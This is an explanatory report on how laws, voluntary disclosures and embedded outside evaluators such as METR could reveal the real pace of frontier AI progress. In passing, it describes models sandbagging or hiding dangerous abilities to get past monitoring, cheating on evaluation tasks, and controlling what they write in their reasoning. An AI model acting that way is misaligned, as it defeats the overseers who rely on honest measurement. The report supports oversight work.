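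## What developers must disclose and what they choose to disclose

Most checks available to forecasters need information that only the developer has, such as when it finished a model, how it ran a test and which results it left out. As of December 2026, no law requires developers to publish enough of this information for outsiders to place a new model on a capability trend line. The laws in California, New York and the EU mainly require documents about severe risks, and they cover capability scores only if the scores bear on such a risk.

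### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control.

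The law requires the release report only for models above the compute threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of covered models every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which models meet it.

The law requires each company to summarise the results of all the assessments described in its own safety framework. The company therefore chooses its own tests, but it can't leave out one that turned out badly. The summary needn't include token limits, tools or the number of attempts, so a company that tested a model half-heartedly could publish an accurate summary of a misleadingly low result.

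A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold just after a model crossed it, though not secretly. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do something like this whenever a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. Anthropic reworded some of its thresholds in its August 2026 risk report, and its threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts.

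SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state could therefore know about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 for months before forecasters do, but could not tell them.

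A limited launch counts as a release if outside companies can use the model, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer could try to delay its report by describing its first customers as evaluators.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. If a framework contained a growth-rate trigger, a large developer that knowingly reported a false slope ratio could violate the second ban. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect many debatable choices of break date or benchmark.

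The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 hours. Even if the state were certain to catch a false statement, the fine alone would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than $1 million from making the statement.

SB 53 might also cover some sandbagging. Developers have 15 days to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This could include a model that hid a dangerous ability in an ordinary capability test. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the deception, and OpenAI doubts that it could catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging covertly.

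### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report, and the items that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists for it include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but no test results.

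The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. A well-funded company that kept its best models for its own research could now lead the field and still avoid the extra duties, because it might have little revenue.

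New York goes further than California in some ways. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

The EU asks for much more detail but keeps most of it private. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching $10^{25}$ training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model with systemic risk on the market.

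The Code's report covers the results of evaluations relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These could show officials whether a model refused, ran out of tokens or cheated. METR found cheating in 16% of apparent successes on its longest tasks. If the same share of all runs involved cheating, five random runs would include at least one case 58% of the time. Companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

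How far the Act applies to internal models is disputed, because it regulates models placed on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point. Its penalties are far larger than the American ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a formal request with misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

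| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Covers models developed or operating in the state, but the public report is due only at release | Disputed |
| Which results | Summaries of tests in the company's own framework | None in the basic public report | Evaluations relevant to systemic risk |
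| Test settings | Not required | Not in the basic public report | Required in the report to the AI Office |
| Timing | By release | By release | Before sale, then at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| Maximum penalty for a misleading statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Bills in Congress and the White House accord

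The US has no federal law of this kind. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

The three most serious proposals in early December are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

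FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement gives companies a reason to make their models score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, and to keep using a model internally while they wait for approval. If the approval process lengthened over time, it would also flatten the capability trend visible to the public.

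The SAFE AI bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Because the limit would apply to the slope of the trend, the choice of break date, index and baseline would affect whether a company was breaking the law. Government evaluators would at least be able to see the internal models and the original test results. Most of the bill's measures would start after 18 months, enough time for five doublings of the time horizon at the recent rate. If officials then set the limit relative to growth during those months, companies would benefit from making that growth look as fast as possible.

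AI companies have also signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safer systems and said that discussing perplexity could help. His remarks suggest the accord hadn't settled on a shared measure of capability by late November. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

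### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish by choice

Anthropic published three measurements of its own research in September 2026 and invited other developers to do the same. The measurements describe how the company produces models rather than how well the models score. Anthropic said in the announcement that it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

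A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists the results and what outsiders would need in order to check them.

| Measurement | Anthropic's result | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Claude led 26% of the work in August and at least collaborated on over 90%; none was fully autonomous | A common method, and a check of the AI model that grades the work |
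| Oversight of AI agents | Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch, and independent attempts to get past them |
| Computing power | Safety research received 6% of the compute used for AI research in one week of July | Published categories, and a repeat of the classification on a random sample |

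The first measurement could show an acceleration before it appeared in any benchmark. But the result depends on where Anthropic draws the line between an AI that leads and one that collaborates. Almost two thirds of the work was in the "collaborates" category, so a slightly looser definition of "leads" could change the headline figure substantially. The company could also assign the same work to more or fewer agents without changing how fast its research progressed.

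The oversight figures are hard to interpret without the detection rate. A monitor that blocks 0.002% of actions could be catching all the misbehaviour of agents that rarely misbehave, or a tenth of the misbehaviour of agents that misbehave ten times as often. The compute data cover a single week, from 13 to 20 July, and may be unrepresentative if that week fell just before or just after a large training run. Anthropic adds that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing.

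Risk reports contain more about individual models, but they come out late. Anthropic published one in February and the next in August. If another follows in February 2027, a model that staff started using just after the August report's July cut-off would first appear in a report seven months later. At the recent rate, that is almost two doublings of the time horizon. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

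In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

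This account is plausible and resembles Anthropic's explanation of Claude Mythos Preview in April. But it leaves the most important choices to the company, including which tests go into the index and how far above the line a model must be to count as a change of pace. In late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI was making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, but an index of overall progress can't show whether that happened.

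These disclosures are valuable, but companies could stop making them at any time. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute complained in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards.

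### Rules that would make distortion harder

A useful disclosure rule would cover the decisions that companies can currently make without telling anyone. The simplest way to reveal models that companies never release is to require a register of large training runs. For each run, the developer would record the start date, the computing power used, the first day that most employees could use the model, and whether the company released the model, retired it or kept it for internal use. METR obtained the employee-access dates for Anthropic's unreleased models, and Brinsa points out that these dates put them on the same timeline as public ones.

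The EU's two-week notification is a partial version of such a register. A fixed compute threshold would miss more frontier models as training methods improved, so a register could list each company's ten largest runs of the year, whatever their size. To stop a company from keeping a large run off the list by splitting it into smaller ones, the register would add up the compute for all the stages that led to a model, as SB 53 does for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

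Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that auditors could use to check the register. Companies would log every computing job, with its purpose, user, model and GPU-hours, and publish the totals. In their example, research into new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% during a slowdown. They think the basic version wouldn't withstand companies' strong incentives to cheat during a slowdown, but extra auditing could limit the error to around 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 20% could really be using 26%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large slowdown, but not to enforce a precise limit.

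A deadline for disclosing internal results would prevent a growing release delay from making the trend look flatter. The countdown should start on the first day of wide internal use, because a deadline that starts at release never applies to a model that stays private. With a 30-day limit, outsiders would be less than a third of a doubling behind at the recent pace. The results needn't be extensive. A score on one established index and a few tests of research ability would have shown that Anthropic's Model 2 was unusually useful for research despite its modest general score.

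Declaring tests in advance is much like registering a medical trial. Before testing a model, the developer would file a list of tests, along with the tools, token limit, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. Changing only the treatment of cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270. If announcing the tests early would let the developer train for them, the evaluator could file the list privately and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list. Anyone could later recompute the code to confirm that the list hadn't changed.

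Companies should also report how many variants they tried, so that readers can estimate how much of the best score came from luck. If a company reported 10 equally good variants on Arena but had tried 50, readers would underestimate the effect of luck by only about 8 points. A requirement to report every score would be stricter, but it would need a limit because developers test many unfinished versions during training. It could cover every version tested after training ended, and any earlier result that the company cited publicly or used in a safety decision.

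Finally, insiders need protection when they report a distortion. SB 53's new protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who runs tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably not someone who selects benchmarks for a general index. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Protection is weakest for employees who report legal distortions, such as the choice of a convenient break date.

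A disclosure law would close part of that gap by making some of those distortions illegal, and it could protect all employees and contractors who report them. Making them even modestly more willing to speak would matter. If protection raised each insider's chance of exposing a distortion from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one would expose it would exceed 25% with ten insiders instead of 29.

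### Objections to disclosure

Developers' most common objection to disclosure is that it helps their competitors. METR noted in its assessment of Anthropic that the company had redacted material to avoid accelerating other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. The concern is reasonable for training methods. A benchmark score reveals much less, although it can still show rivals that a result is achievable and encourage them to race.

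When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic published its own losses within weeks, and Kaplan acknowledged that AI companies rarely share such data. This suggests that some of the reluctance to disclose comes from not wanting to go first. A rule for every company would solve that problem, but it wouldn't address competition from foreign companies it doesn't cover.

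A rule could also let developers publish only scores and dates while regulators kept the details of training confidential. A 60-day delay before publication would leave public forecasts about half a doubling behind, which might be acceptable in exchange for wider participation. Redactions would still cause disputes. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify what they remove from published documents and to keep the original for five years, but METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted information.

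Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality. Criminals could use detailed results from hacking or weapons tests to choose which model to steal or which safeguards to attack. Spies would also want a register of training runs. California limits access to internal-use reports to officials who need them, which is a sensible precaution but also keeps the reports from forecasters. The best compromise is probably to publish a model's date and general capability score, and to give officials the detailed results of danger tests. OpenAI did something close to this when it announced that Astra had reached its critical level for cyber capabilities, which was useful to the public even without a list of successful attacks.

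Reporting also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If full compliance cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.01% at one earning $20 billion. The revenue thresholds in California and New York address this problem, but they also exempt a well-funded research company that sells nothing. Spending on computing power would be a better basis for the exemption. Regulators could also pay for the tests, since outside evaluators already do much of this work.

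The objection to mandatory reporting most specific to trend lines is that companies would know which scores to optimize. If the law named five benchmarks, developers would train for those five, and the trend would become less informative just as more rules came to depend on it. Mowshowitz raises a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment tests, because the company knows in advance what it will measure.

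Regulators could reduce this problem by drawing the tests at random after a model is finished. Suppose they choose five tests from a pool of 50, and the company has prepared specially for ten of the 50. On average, the company will have prepared for only one of the five chosen, and there is a 31% chance that it will have prepared for none. To raise its score reliably, the company would have to prepare for most of the pool, which is closer to making the model better in general. Different models would take different tests, but an index like the ECI can place the models on one scale as long as enough of the tests overlap.

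Random tests wouldn't stop a company or a model from underperforming on all of them. They also make each score noisier, so a growth-rate trigger would need results from more models to detect a change of pace. Adding a small fixed set of tests would help, because a company that trained for those tests would improve faster on them than on the random ones. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls current public disclosure about AI development minimal and proposes reporting in five categories, including the science of general AI progress. Such broad reporting gives companies more numbers to manage, but also makes it harder to keep them all consistent with a false trend.

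## Outside evaluators with access to internal models

Even with strict disclosure rules, the public relies on each company's account of its models. Outside evaluators with internal access can compare that account with the company's records. They can look for more capable models than the ones the company reports, tests run at less than full effort, and published results that aren't typical.

METR had an early, limited version of this access when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating.

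The checklist still depends on the company's honesty, but it makes hiding something riskier. A company can leave a fact out of a launch post without lying, but would have to lie to hide it when asked directly. Reading a model's reasoning depends less on the company's honesty, though it works less well on models such as GPT-6 Astra that can control what they write in their reasoning.

### An unsupported conclusion that METR still accepted

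Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its May 2026 review that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had sped them up.

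METR's most important objection was that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought such acceleration was happening at Anthropic.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The review therefore judged the risk separately from the quality of Anthropic's argument. METR published an updated version of the review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, but recommended the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first sent it.

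### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more to work with for its November assessment. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

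Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, data on each stage of training, its own estimates of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR's chart includes unreleased models labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and an early version of Model 3.

METR could therefore see that better models existed, but it was less able to check how well Anthropic had tested them. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems.

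METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models for benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison could understate its progress.

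According to Mowshowitz, the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card. They also weakened the argument that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump followed by progress at the old pace, which someone could still make from public models alone. Sharing these scores moved the estimate closer to Anthropic's own threshold, which is some evidence that the company wasn't trying to hide an acceleration.

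### Several slopes from one chart

Readers could still test METR's interpretation with the points that remained on the chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways because METR's trend lines seemed to frame the data too strongly.

One version of the analysis allowed both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope afterwards. It fitted the data well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another began the later period ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research, and the ratio of the slopes was 1.69.

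A small jump can explain most of the difference from METR's 1.9. Suppose the pace rises from 15 to 25 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.67, and one model adds a one-off 3 points a third of the way through the year at the faster pace. If models come out evenly over that year, a single line fitted to all of them rises by about 29 points a year, so the ratio appears to be 1.93. A 3-point gain is well within the error bars on a single model's score.

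| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a ten-week wait | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

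The trend also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes can't last. Anthropic may have used the Mythos models to train its smaller ones, which would let them catch up for a while, but dprkay considers this only a partial explanation.

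dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. dprkay also accepts that the apparent change could be noise. Almost every version of the chart shows some acceleration, but the public points can't establish whether the pace has doubled.

### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

That uncertainty matters because Anthropic's growth-rate trigger is set at a doubling. If the error in METR's main estimate is roughly lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above two. A rule that required only a 25% chance of this would have been triggered, but one that required the whole interval to be above two would not.

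METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR used an average that may include a relatively slow period before late 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been a hypothetical 17 points a year instead of 15, growth of 29 points a year would be 1.7 times the baseline instead of 1.9.

METR judged it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had also become less confident that the speed-up was below a factor of two, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

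### AI's share of the acceleration

The trigger also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would have caused most but not all of the doubling, so a company could dispute whether the condition was met.

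The published evidence for the 80% figure is thin. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers can't compare it with METR's.

In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, found the figure surprisingly close to an estimate of the speedup researchers would need for AI to double the pace of progress.

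The calculation starts from two sources of progress: more training compute, which contributes growth $g_c$, and better methods, which contribute $g_a$. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_c+g_a)-g_c}{g_a} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

This factor is 3 if compute and methods contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributes half as much. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps 10.

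The agreement between 10 and 12 only weakly supports METR's conclusion. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, and its result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The poll relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in METR's trial.

### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

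For example, METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The hidden evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Most but not all of the METR team agreed on a figure of about two.

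Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors, but a company that wanted to mislead readers could use the same right to remove evidence selectively. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing the redacted and full versions. Anthropic sent METR both when it drafted its 2025 report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But this check isn't routine, and in the May 2026 review METR did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of its risk report.

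### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff wider access. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026), they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

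OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). OpenAI can ask these organisations to redact confidential information or delay publication. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

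| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow redactions; any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
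| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this and any redactions affected its conclusions |
| Other restrictions on publishing | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to use what employees say | No results about internal-only models |

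*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which include a rule about employees' statements. The rule could keep rumours out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The last restriction on Transluce matters most for capability trends. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will study at least one internal-only model over six weeks, but that only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public won't learn from Transluce's report how that model compares with released ones.

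The planned assessments at OpenAI also focus on alignment and safeguards rather than the pace of progress. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Even if every assessment goes well, outsiders will have no independent estimate of OpenAI's pace of progress like the one METR made for Anthropic.

Apollo Research and OpenAI already disagree about how much access OpenAI agreed to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described six staff working for four months across training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had narrowed the scope to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI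 Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers worry the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo could complain publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### Auditing how companies use their computing power

Evaluators who receive a list of internal models have to trust that it is complete. They could check it against records of computing power, because training a strong model takes a lot of chips. Dean and Larsen designed their compute audit to verify a slowdown, but its logs could also reveal an unreported model.

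A company would log its computing jobs and convert its use of different chips into a common unit. It would use AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from other work, and estimate how much capacity was idle. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the totals and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

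The company would choose those projects in proportion to the compute they used. If it had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45%. To catch the mislabelling, the auditor would also have to recognise the project as capability research from its description.

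Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could get around the audit by using computing power outside its own records or by classifying capability research as something else. They warn that both could happen without outright deception, as staff adapt to what the audit measures. Executives could also lie, or staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial disclosures.

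No company has tested Dean and Larsen's estimate of a 6% error under a real slowdown. If the figure refers to total compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in one of their examples. An audit with that error could detect a very large hidden training run, but not a small specialised one. It also wouldn't measure how capable the resulting model was.

### Dependence on the company

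All of the access at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. An evaluator might soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, though, because Anthropic gave it much wider access about three months after the critical review in May.

Money could create similar pressure. METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, but both depend on the companies for some resources. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator that could be worth that much to the company it evaluates has a potential conflict of interest, even if it behaves well.

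There are also few evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, and METR has now also agreed to work inside OpenAI. If the same few people assess several companies, their mistakes could affect every company's estimates.

Cotra makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors normally check standardised claims with agreed methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. The pace of capability growth is easier to define, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that how to measure it isn't settled either. More researchers would need to see the evidence to work out which assumptions are reasonable.

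Legislators, like the public, have failed to get the omitted information from Anthropic. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't provide the full version or the omitted information, even to the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence, which could let officials examine it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.
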